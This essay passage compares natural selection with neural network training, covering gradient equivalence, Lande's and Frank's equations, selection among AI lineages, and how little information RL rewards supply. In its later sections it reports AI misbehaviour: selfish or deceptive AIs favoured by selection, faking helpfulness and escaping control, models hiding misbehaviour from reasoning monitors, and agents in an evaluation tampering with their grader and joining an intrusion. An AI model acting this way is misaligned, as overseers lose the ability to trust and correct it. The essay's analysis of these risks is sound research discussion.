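The objection about step size has an answer in some cases. In 2021, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues analysed a similar process in which the "genome" is a neural network's weights. At each step, the program adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The program keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where β sets how strict the selection is.

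When σ is small, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise of variance σ² in each weight. The program accepts every improvement but rejects a fraction of the changes for the worse. That fraction grows in proportion to the slope, so the average step is also proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. The match with gradient descent fails if β is infinite, because the program then rejects every change for the worse, however slight.

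Averaging over many independent runs from the same starting weights cancels the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

A single run can look quite different from the average. With σ at 0.01 and β at 10, the learning rate is 0.0005, so on a slope of 1 the directed part of each step is 0.0005 and the random part is typically 20 times as large. The noise is also independent for each weight, so nostalgebraist's other objection still applies.

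Whitelam and colleagues took their rule for keeping changes from physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, starts instead from population genetics and shows that the Gillespie-Orr model of mutational landscapes also becomes equivalent to SGD in a limiting case. Researchers who train neural networks often distinguish flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, from sharp ones. Kucharavy and colleagues used the connection with SGD to explain a similar pattern in biology called "survival of the flattest", in which digital organisms that tolerate mutations can displace fitter but more fragile ones when mutation rates are high.

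### Lande's equation

Biologists have had a gradient equation of their own since the 1970s, when Russell Lande published

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is a list of the average values of several traits in a population, and W̄ is average fitness. ∇ ln W̄ is the direction in which the logarithm of average fitness rises fastest. G is a table showing the genetic variance of each trait and how the traits vary together.

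*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives Lande's equation from the Price equation. The first assumption is that offspring resemble their parents on average, which leaves only the first term of the Price equation, the slope of fitness times the variance of the trait. The second is that fitness is nearly a straight line over the range of types in the population, so the slope is the same throughout. Dividing by average fitness then turns the slope of fitness into the slope of its logarithm, which gives Lande's equation.

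Suppose that, in the maize whose height and ear size vary together, height has a genetic variance of 100 cm², ear length has a genetic variance of 4 cm², and the covariance between them is 10 cm². Suppose also that log fitness rises by 0.02 for each centimetre of height and does not depend on ear length. Height then increases by 100 × 0.02 = 2 cm and ear length by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 cm, whereas plain gradient ascent would not change ear length.

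Genetic variance therefore plays the role that the learning rate plays in training, except that it can differ between directions and can turn the population away from the steepest path. Engineers can set a learning rate for any weight, but a population can't set its own variance, and selection can't change the population in a direction in which the organisms don't vary.

Lande's equation describes the average change and omits the noise. Vanchurin argues that the learning algorithm evolution most resembles depends on how the population's variance relates to the noise in selection. Under one relation it would be plain stochastic gradient ascent, and under another it would be closer to Adam. Biologists have measured genetic variances many times, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured the noise. So even if evolution follows a gradient, biologists can't yet say which kind of gradient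 method it is.

### Frank's general law

Frank extends this product of variance and slope, M·f, into a law that covers both evolution and machine learning:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M rescales the force in each direction. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, and ξ is noise with mean zero. Frank gets from populations to a single network by letting the population shrink towards its average. The slope of fitness across the population then becomes the ordinary gradient at one point, and M no longer has to be a variance.

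| Process | M | b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Average change between parent and offspring |
| Plain SGD | One learning rate for every weight | None |
| SGD with momentum | One learning rate for every weight | Continued movement in the direction of earlier steps |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature, so steps are longer where the slope changes slowly | None |
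| Adam | A separate scale for each weight, based on its recent gradients | Momentum |

This shows exactly where two processes differ. But the law is a notation, like the Price equation it is based on. Any change fits it if b can include whatever the slope doesn't explain. So the fact that Adam and natural selection both fit it tells us very little about whether they behave alike.

### Which optimisers could be evolution?

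Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use the law to label the parts of a given algorithm, but not to find out which evolutionary process would produce it, or whether any could. Grimmer tries to find this out by starting from a population and working towards the algorithms.

His population reproduces asexually. Each offspring's genome differs from its parent's by a random mutation with variance μ² in every direction, and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. He follows one group whose genomes form a narrow bell curve with variance V. In one generation, selection moves the group's average genome by V times the slope of log fitness, which is Lande's equation again, and mutation increases the variance by μ².

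The variance keeps growing until the bell curve is too wide for the approximation to work. Grimmer therefore divides the group into narrower ones and follows one of them at random. Suppose that the heights of people in a town have a variance of 100 cm². If we divide them into bell-shaped groups that each have a variance of 60, the averages of those groups will have a variance of 40. Someone who picks a group at random gets less variation, and also an average that is off by a random amount. Grimmer identifies this random shift with genetic drift, and its variance has to be

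W = μ² − (V_next − V_now)

where V_now and V_next are the variances of the groups he follows in this generation and the next. V acts as the learning rate, so the rule links the learning rate to the noise. Let μ² be 0.0001. If the learning rate stays at 0.001, the noise has a variance of 0.0001. If it falls to 0.0005 in one generation, that generation's noise has a variance of 0.0006. It can never rise by more than 0.0001 per generation, because only mutation supplies new variation.

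According to Grimmer, any gradient method that obeys this rule faithfully simulates one lineage in an evolving population, provided that V is small compared with the curvature of the landscape. Plain SGD qualifies if the right noise is added. So do many approximations to Newton's method and to natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes a probability distribution, though some of these approximations need a small adjustment. Grimmer has to choose the width of the next group before knowing where it will land, so the scale of a step can't depend on the gradient at that step. Methods that set the scale from recent gradients therefore have to leave out the newest one.

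Adam needs a bigger change because of its momentum, an average of past gradients that it adds to each step. Momentum keeps Adam moving for a while even on flat ground, where a population can drift at random but selection can't carry it in any particular direction. Frank's table lists momentum under b. Grimmer's derivation replaces it with extra variance along the direction of past movement, which strengthens selection that already points that way and has no effect when the slope is zero.

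He tested the altered version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard problem with a curved, narrow ridge that leads to a peak. Plain gradient ascent needed a learning rate of about 0.000003 to satisfy his conditions there, far below the mutation variance of 0.0001, and it wandered more or less at random. Both Adam and the altered Adam handled the ridge. The problem has only two dimensions, so the result is evidence of little more than that the alteration doesn't badly impair Adam.

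Grimmer's model also partly answers nostalgebraist's objections. Its learning rate doesn't depend on the gradient. Its environment can change at random between generations, as the batch changes between training steps, so two weights can receive correlated updates. But the model also adds genetic drift, which engineers don't normally include when they train a language model. An ordinary training run is therefore not a faithful simulation of evolution in Grimmer's sense, although a modified run could be.

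"Faithful" also means less than it might seem to. Grimmer can divide the population however he chooses and get the same total, provided he follows every lineage and weights each by its accumulated fitness. At one extreme, he can follow single individuals. A single individual has no variance, so selection does nothing within its lineage, which follows a random walk. The few lineages that happen to move uphill leave the most descendants and come to dominate. At the other extreme, he can follow the whole population, which climbs without any drift. An efficient optimiser corresponds to a lineage that climbs quickly. Such a lineage may be very rare, so we can't infer from its existence that a typical lineage would do as well.

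### Same direction, different results

The shared mathematics supports a claim about the next small step. A population and a network on the same slope will, on average, change in the same direction if the population varies equally in every direction or if training rescales its steps to match the population's variation. Neither process looks ahead, and both can stop at a local peak. Evolution is a sound analogy for making these points about training.

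Two processes can move in the same average direction but differ enormously in how much progress they make per trial. In Sourbut's model, a random mutation to a network with a billion weights typically has only about 1/32,000 of its length in the uphill direction, because the length is spread over a billion directions. The gradient calculation used in training gives the slope for all billion weights at once. The total distance also depends on the number of steps and how the slope changes along the way, which a one-step equation does not include.

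Systems that follow the same rule can still arrive at different designs. For example, two populations might start from the same point on a landscape, with one peak to the north, another to the east, and a slope that rises to the north-east. Even if both obey Lande's equation throughout, the population that varies mainly from north to south will tend to climb the northern peak, while the one that varies mainly from east to west will tend to climb the eastern peak.

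The gradient is even less informative about aims. In Hubinger and colleagues' red-door mazes, changes that make an agent seek doors and changes that make it seek red things can both raise the reward. Which changes training finds depends on the network and its starting point. Sourbut thinks his proof may slightly support the idea that selecting for things that achieve X needn't produce things that want X, though he never thought the idea needed that support. For more specific predictions, such as how a trained system will generalise, he expects direct evidence about AI systems to override the analogy quite easily.

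## How a single trained model differs from a population under selection

Sourbut's simplest proof reduces the population to two competitors, and Grimmer's derivation follows one lineage at a time. Both simplifications make a population look more like a network in training than it is. A population contains many different organisms at once, most of which leave no lasting descendants, whereas training repeatedly changes a single set of weights.

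### One network and many organisms

A population can explore several designs at once because its members differ. If one group gets stuck at a poor local optimum, descendants of another group with a better design can take over. A single training run that gets stuck has no other group to replace it. Noise from its batches may move it away, and developers can start again from different weights, but a single run is worse than a population at finding very different designs. It is much better at making small improvements, because the gradient covers every weight at once.

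Inheritance also makes training stronger, because each step begins with exactly the weights that the last step produced, including everything the model has just learned. An animal passes on its genes, but its offspring must learn for themselves. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares it with Darwinian evolution and with evolution that AI agents direct themselves. Even with perfect copying, a network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses its skill at the first, because all its skills share the same weights.

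A gradient step can weaken one habit of a model and leave most of the others nearly untouched, whereas when a fox catches a rabbit, all the rabbit's genes go with it, including the good ones. Training therefore wastes less than natural selection, but it is also less thorough at removing unwanted habits. Once RL has made a bad response rare, say one in 10,000 attempts, training seldom has an occasion to penalise it directly, and the ability to produce it may remain in the weights.

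Sex allows useful mutations from two different families to end up in the same descendant. It also separates useful genes from harmful ones nearby on the chromosome, so that selection can act on each of them. A network gets much of this benefit without sex. If learning from one example in a batch would improve spelling and learning from another would improve arithmetic, a single training step makes both changes to the same weights, provided they don't conflict. In this respect, training is again stronger than selection on a population.

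Shuffling genes has another effect, which is harder to compare with AI training. A gene with new partners in every generation usually spreads best by helping to build a healthy organism. But some mice carry a cluster of genes, the t haplotype, that escapes the shuffling. It cripples sperm that lack it, so it spreads even though it harms the mice. The weights in a network don't reproduce separately, and gradient descent changes all of them to lower the same loss, so there is no obvious way for some weights to be favoured at the network's expense. Some researchers worry about a loosely similar problem, in which a model behaves in ways that steer its own training. The lack of separate reproduction makes training different from evolution, but not clearly stronger or weaker.

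### When success depends on everyone else

In a population, the value of a trait can depend on how many others have it. Sex ratios are the standard example, and biologists usually credit the explanation to Ronald Fisher. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and produces 160 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average eight young each and females average two. Parents that have more sons than usual will therefore have more grandchildren, and genes for having sons will spread. As males become more common, their advantage shrinks. It disappears when the sexes are equally common, assuming that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females, parents of daughters have the advantage.

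Selection can keep the sex ratio at one to one for a million years. At exactly one to one, there is no pressure on the average parent to change, but pressure appears as soon as the ratio moves and grows as it moves further. So we can't infer from a steady trait that selection on it would be weak if it changed.

Ordinary training has nothing like this, since a correct answer to a maths problem earns the same reward whether the model gives it once in 100 attempts or 99 times. The average reward is highest when the model always gives a top-scoring response, so reward alone won't preserve a mixture of better and worse ones. Developers who want variety have to add something, such as a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

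The nearest case in machine learning is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Suppose the program plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, paper scores an average of 0.25 against this opponent, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.25. Training will make paper more common, which will make scissors score better, and then rock. Some move will have an advantage unless the program plays all three equally often.

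This program may circle around the equal mixture without settling there, unlike the sex ratio, which tends to return to balance. Developers can reduce the circling by also training the program against older versions of itself. Self-play can make training considerably stronger over a long run, because the opponent improves whenever the program does. Against a fixed opponent, the program might soon win every game and have nothing more to learn from it.

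### Training as selective breeding

Some alignment writers think training should be compared to selective breeding, not to selection in the wild. Breeders choose the trait they want, see the results in each generation, and can change course or stop. Developers similarly choose the text, tasks and rewards, test the model as they go, and can return to an earlier version if they dislike the results.

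Like the breeder of Sotala's moths, people who bred dogs selected for particular traits, such as good behaviour around people. The results are fairly reassuring by that standard. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and human faces trigger a strong response of the bonding hormone oxytocin in them. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

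Training may even have some advantages over breeding. Breeders must wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas developers can use a gradient to work out how to adjust each weight. A language model can also learn a detailed concept of what its developers want, and no dog genome contains anything similar. But the model might not be motivated by that concept. Base models can imitate characters whose behaviour their developers would hate.

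Breeders select for traits they can see, and can end up with harmful ones they didn't intend. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich quote Charles Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich point out that before modern genetics, breeders had no idea how inheritance worked at the molecular level, and new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous. AI developers have much the same problem when they reward responses that people like and get a model that flatters its users.

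A breeder can stop only after noticing that something is wrong, which may be easier with dogs than with an advanced AI because dogs don't know that anyone is breeding them. Dogs are also much less capable than we are, so we can learn little from their behaviour about what they would do with more power. For example, a superintelligent dog might love people and still replace its owner with someone who stayed home all day.

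The breeding analogy therefore supports the claim that deliberate selection can change a chosen trait quickly, but it gives much less reason to expect unmeasured traits to stay the same.

### Populations of AI systems

Although each training run has only one network, the AI industry contains something closer to a population. Developers run many copies of a model, build new models from old ones and withdraw those that do badly. Users choose among the products, and revenue from popular models helps fund their successors. So models vary, inherit some traits from earlier models, and differ in how many descendants they have.

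Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is enough for natural selection. Hendrycks (2024), in lecture slides with the same title, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control and could be catastrophic.

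Natural selection can also produce altruism, mainly towards relatives or where helpers get something in return. Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold for AIs that are far more capable than people. He expects companies and governments to adopt whatever agents help them beat their rivals, even if those agents are deceptive and seek power, and to hand them more and more decisions. He thinks this could happen quickly because AIs can reproduce much faster than animals.

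His conclusion depends heavily on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs would count as selfish even if it had no interest in its own survival.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AIs are subject to it, he needs only variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, which selective breeding also has. But to show that the AIs will be selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses what reproduces. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on what the breeder wants, though. People have also bred fighting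 dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs, so a domesticated AI need not be safe.

They also consider AI development a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, while evolution mostly works through small accidental ones. Companies borrow one another's ideas, which mixes the lineages and makes it harder for selection to act on them separately. Humans also still decide which systems to build and release, so GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

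Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not produce results that no company wants. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished danger. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the costs contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular.

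This is a good reply to the claim that selection makes AIs selfish by default, if "selfish" means having an unconditional goal of continuing to exist, as Boudry and Friederich define it. It is less effective against the broader definition. Customers can easily tell that a plane has crashed, but they may be happy to buy an AI that is more useful and harder to understand, and a gradual loss of human influence might not reduce its makers' sales. Hendrycks could therefore be right that selection produces AIs with selfish effects, even if Boudry and Friederich are right that it doesn't give them selfish goals by default.

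An AI that understood how people select AIs could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this argument is close to circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish. They add that selfishness could build up gradually only if designers failed to select against it for many generations. Their first point shows that hiding can't explain how selfishness begins. But it might begin in another way, such as through an accident of training, and selection could then spread it among models that pass the tests.

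They do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power. If AIs deliberately designed their successors, their evolution would no longer be blind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) tries to describe such systems. It replaces the random mutations of biological theory with a directed walk through a tree of possible programs, and expects humans to control reproduction, at least at first, by deciding which systems get computing power.

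### When selection favours helping humans

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AIs that use some of their own resources to help people. In their model, a lineage consists of many AI instances that share weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses a fraction c of its resources to help humans or uses all its resources to make more instances.

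In any cycle there is a probability p that a shock, such as a failure of the shared infrastructure, hits every instance in the lineage at once. Humans restore each helpful instance with probability s and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. The lineage also has some ability to restore itself. If humans offer no other rewards and s is above one half, the share of helpful behaviour that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run is

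f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r is 2s − 1, h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and h_H is the human capacity to restore it. If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, f* is 0 or 1.

The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of helping as insurance. It is greater when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. The second term is leakage, the human support that reaches instances that didn't help. The third is substitution, which arises because a lineage that can restore itself needs less human support.

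Suppose that shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If humans identify the helpful instances correctly 95% of the time, leakage reduces this to about 15%. At 90% accuracy it is about 8%, and below about 86% selection favours no helping. Even with perfect targeting, helping disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of the human capacity.

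Human gratitude gives helpful AIs a selective advantage only if humans reward them more than their rivals. If helpful AIs make humanity richer and humans then support all AIs equally, the helpful lineages use up resources by helping while their rivals share the benefit. But if humans reliably give helpful instances enough extra resources in normal times to replace what they use, selection favours helping all the time.

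Lineages in this model do best with a mixture of helping and not helping because all their members face the same shocks. A lineage that never helps can lose everything in one shock, and one that always helps gives up a lot in every cycle. The mixture differs in cause from an even sex ratio, because a lineage's best share of helping doesn't depend on how common helping is among other lineages. Mixing is an advantage only if instances choose independently. If they all acted alike in each cycle, selection would generally favour always helping or never helping. This is a concern for copies of the same model, which may respond to similar situations in much the same way.

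Lo and Zhao also let selection act on the humans. Checking which AIs are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check may enjoy the same benefits. If the benefits are entirely shared, the checkers die out. If checkers get some private benefit, they can persist, but only if enough people are already checking to make AIs helpful. Here a behaviour becomes more advantageous as it becomes more common, so selection tends to push it to an extreme, whereas selection on sex ratios pushes them towards the middle.

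In another version, humans penalise unhelpful AIs by reducing the number of copies they make. Suppose that evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time, and that an AI makes 10% fewer copies if it really helps, 15% fewer if it convincingly fakes helping, and 20% fewer if it escapes human control. Selection then favours real helping only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, openly unhelpful AIs make more copies than helpful ones. With a penalty of 90%, faking does better than helping, because occasional mistakes leave an honest helper with about 82% of its potential copies, while a faker keeps 85%.

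All these results are theorems, so they hold for any population that fits the assumptions, but real AI systems may not form such a population. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, partly because the quantities are so hard to estimate. Selection was also slow in three simulated cases, where a population typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to the favoured share after human control ended. At two cycles a year, that is at least three centuries, and developers would surely redesign their systems many times before then.

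The paper does cite observations of AI systems evading their evaluators. When developers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These cases make the faking strategy more plausible, but they concern behaviour within one training process or test and don't measure selection among lineages. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its own conditions for applying evolutionary equations to lineages of models, and describes those conditions as more plausible for controlled populations of very small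 models than for the commercial market.

### Selecting models that look aligned

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) ran computer simulations of invented populations of models rather than observing real ones. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief is scored on how good it looks on an alignment test and how much good it really does. Models that look better on the test are more likely to be parents of the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

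The share of deceptive beliefs depended heavily on the correlation between the two scores. If the scores are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs should be deceptive before selection begins. In the simplest simulation, selection raised this to about 35%. With a perfect correlation, the final share was zero.

Eicher increased the strength of selection fifteenfold in the same simulation, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner, since models could only inherit beliefs that were already present. In a more complex version, Eicher added mutation, which introduced new beliefs. Under equally strong selection, the final test score was about 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But in the runs with mutation, the average true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

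Eicher also tried improving the evaluators during the simulation. This alone reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about four percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Combining it with mutation and with tests that changed over time reduced the share by about nine points and kept test scores roughly level. In a simulation, however, the programmer can improve evaluators by raising the correlation between the test and the truth. Developers can't set that correlation directly, and they usually can't measure it for their own tests.

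## How much selection current training applies

Eicher could change the strength of selection in a simulation by changing one number. A real training run has no such number, so researchers have tried to estimate how much information the run gives the model. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Training can favour good behaviour over bad only if it receives information about which is which, so the number of bits limits how finely it can select.

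### Bits per token and per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model can gain from each token in pretraining. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next would provide about 16 bits if all were equally likely. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. The preceding text makes the next token more predictable still, and Ord puts the gain at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

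He checks this against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens of training text. At about 30 bits per parameter, it would have 3 bits of storage per token. The check isn't very strong, because a network probably can't use all that storage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, cites research that found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 only 0.2 bits per token. The article also estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, a third of Ord's figure.

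RL supplies far less information per token than pretraining. The model writes a complete attempt at a task, and if the reward is simply pass or fail, the result provides at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem at release and about 23,000 after a May 2025 update. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on 10,000 tokens could supply 30,000 bits. If an attempt at a long software task takes a million tokens, RL provides at most 0.000001 bits per token, while pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply 3 million bits. Using the lower pretraining estimate of 1 bit per token makes these gaps a third as large, which makes little difference to the argument.

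Even 1 bit per episode is optimistic. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The average information per attempt equals 1 bit only when the pass rate, p, is one half. Suppose the pass rate is 1%. A pass is surprising, so it is worth 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in 100 attempts and contributes 0.066 bits to the average. A failure happens 99 times in 100 but is worth only 0.0145 bits, because it is expected, and contributes 0.014 bits. The total is about 0.08 bits, so about 12 attempts supply as much information as one attempt at a task the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the average falls to 0.011 bits.

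The formula is symmetrical, so a 99% pass rate also yields about 0.08 bits. Ord points out that this could be a problem for developers who want a model to become extremely reliable at something it already does well.

Thinking Machines give a short proof of the ceiling for the usual kind of RL. Each weight update is the direction that would make the response more likely, multiplied by the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than average. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so only the advantage depends on what the task rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward, however many parameters the model has.

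Developers can raise this ceiling by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Models could also learn more from each episode under other kinds of RL, such as those that train them to predict what they will observe. Ord adds that the ceiling is only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in pretraining data, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, has little value.

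### Training a tiny part of the model

If RL supplies so little information, a model shouldn't need many parameters to store what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 17 million numbers. The smallest add-on for it, called rank 1, is one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each. Multiplying them gives a full-sized matrix to add to the original, but training can adjust only 8,192 numbers.

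The team used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on school word problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH. They chose Llama because developers had pretrained the Qwen models on data that improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL has taught them. Training rank-1 add-ons, with about 3 million parameters in total, reached the same best accuracy as training all 8 billion, as far as the team could tell given the noise in RL. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset. Models with add-ons of various sizes improved almost identically to the fully trained model, including on AIME problems outside the training set. Both kinds of training also taught the model to backtrack and check its own work.

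The bit count predicts that a small add-on would be enough in the MATH experiment. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so at 1 bit per attempt it received at most 320,000 bits. The add-on had almost ten times that many parameters. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through 5.3 million episodes of RL, received at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predict that a small add-on would have been enough there too. But when they trained models on example answers, which supply information at every token, the smaller add-ons fell behind after a while, as they would if they had run out of capacity.

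*Tina* describes similar work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. RL with small add-ons gave results that matched, and sometimes beat, those of other RL-trained versions of the same model. But none of these experiments can show how much of the available information the models absorbed, because an add-on with room for 320,000 bits would work just as well if the model needed only a few hundred.

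A few hundred trained parameters may be enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) introduces a much smaller add-on called TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest patterns in each of the model's existing weight matrices and sets up some fixed, random ways of recombining them. Training decides only how much of each recombination to add. All the matrices can share these amounts, so there can be as few as one trained parameter.

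Training 13 parameters with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead gave 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The starting score needs some caution. In the paper's main table of results, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems, while 76.0% is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. So the improvement on GSM8K may be closer to 4 points than to 15. The other tests are more convincing. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion gave 55.2%. (The untrained and fully trained scores come from another team, so the comparison isn't exact.)

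In the GSM8K run, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem on each pass. The rewards for these 90,000 attempts supplied at most 90,000 bits of information. The 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and everything else in the model was fixed in advance. The finished model therefore can't have kept more than 208 bits of information from the rewards, about 0.2% of the 90,000-bit maximum.

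Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. They found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and that Llama hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that RL mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer answers.

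### Why a few bits can change so much

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, initially agreed with Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with the fact that RL often produces large gains within ten training steps, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining. To explain this, he proposed in July 2026 that most of the many bits pretraining supplies have nothing to do with any particular task. Learning whether an author chose "large" or "big", for example, won't help a model fix software. A reward supplies only 1 bit, but that bit is about whether the model succeeded.

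Millidge supports this by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. The text is the same, but imitation gets a signal from every token, so it should work far better if bits per token were what mattered. Millidge says it works less well, though he doesn't cite a particular experiment. The TinyLoRA results also suggest that imitation works less well, although the solutions in that comparison were not the model's own.

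Morris and colleagues offer a similar account of why RL needs so little capacity. Training on a written solution doesn't show which features of the solution matter, so the model is trained to reproduce them all, including the author's turns of phrase. In RL, the model writes many responses to the same problem. Features that help it succeed are consistently associated with higher rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones average out.

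Selecting for successful responses works only if the model already produces some. Suppose a base model solves a problem one time in 64. If training made it produce only its successful responses, in their original proportions, the KL divergence from the base model would be log₂ 64, or 6 bits. This small change would take the model from nearly always failing to always succeeding. If the base model solved the problem one time in a million, the divergence would be only about 20 bits, but training would need about a million attempts, on average, to get the first success.

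Millidge accepts that RL of this kind can't teach a model anything that requires many bits, such as a language. He thinks this is why developers now put so much effort into "mid-training", in which a model learns to predict text that resembles its future tasks before RL begins. His argument also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If the reward is only a proxy, the few bits that RL provides are about the proxy, and the model can get better at it just as quickly as it would have at what the developers want.

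Ord agrees that RL can take a narrow skill far beyond human ability, but he expects the abilities it produces to lack breadth because it provides so little information. DeepMind's early systems played Go at a superhuman level but couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe, and training its Atari system on one game usually made it worse at learning another. Pretraining gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 many abilities that surprised their makers, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. He presents this as a hypothesis. Chu and colleagues found in 2025 that RL carries over to unfamiliar tasks better than training on example answers does, but they didn't compare RL with pretraining, so their result doesn't settle whether Ord is right.

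### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Many researchers think that RL on language models mostly draws out abilities that pretraining supplied. The small add-ons are good evidence for this. Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters of text, so they can't contain much mathematics, and whatever the model needed must have been in it already. Morris and colleagues also cite two findings from 2025. Rajani and colleagues found that RL amplifies a model's existing abilities, whereas training on example answers replaces them. Wang and colleagues found that RL can sometimes work with only one training problem, which could hardly teach a model anything new about mathematics in general. Du, Tang and colleagues likewise found that the base model could already sometimes solve the problems that RL seemed to have taught it to solve.

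But RL can create abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by RL alone, without a pretrained model. It needed an enormous amount of play, as we would expect from RL's low rate of information. In language models, the longer training run in Du and colleagues' study may also have added some ability.

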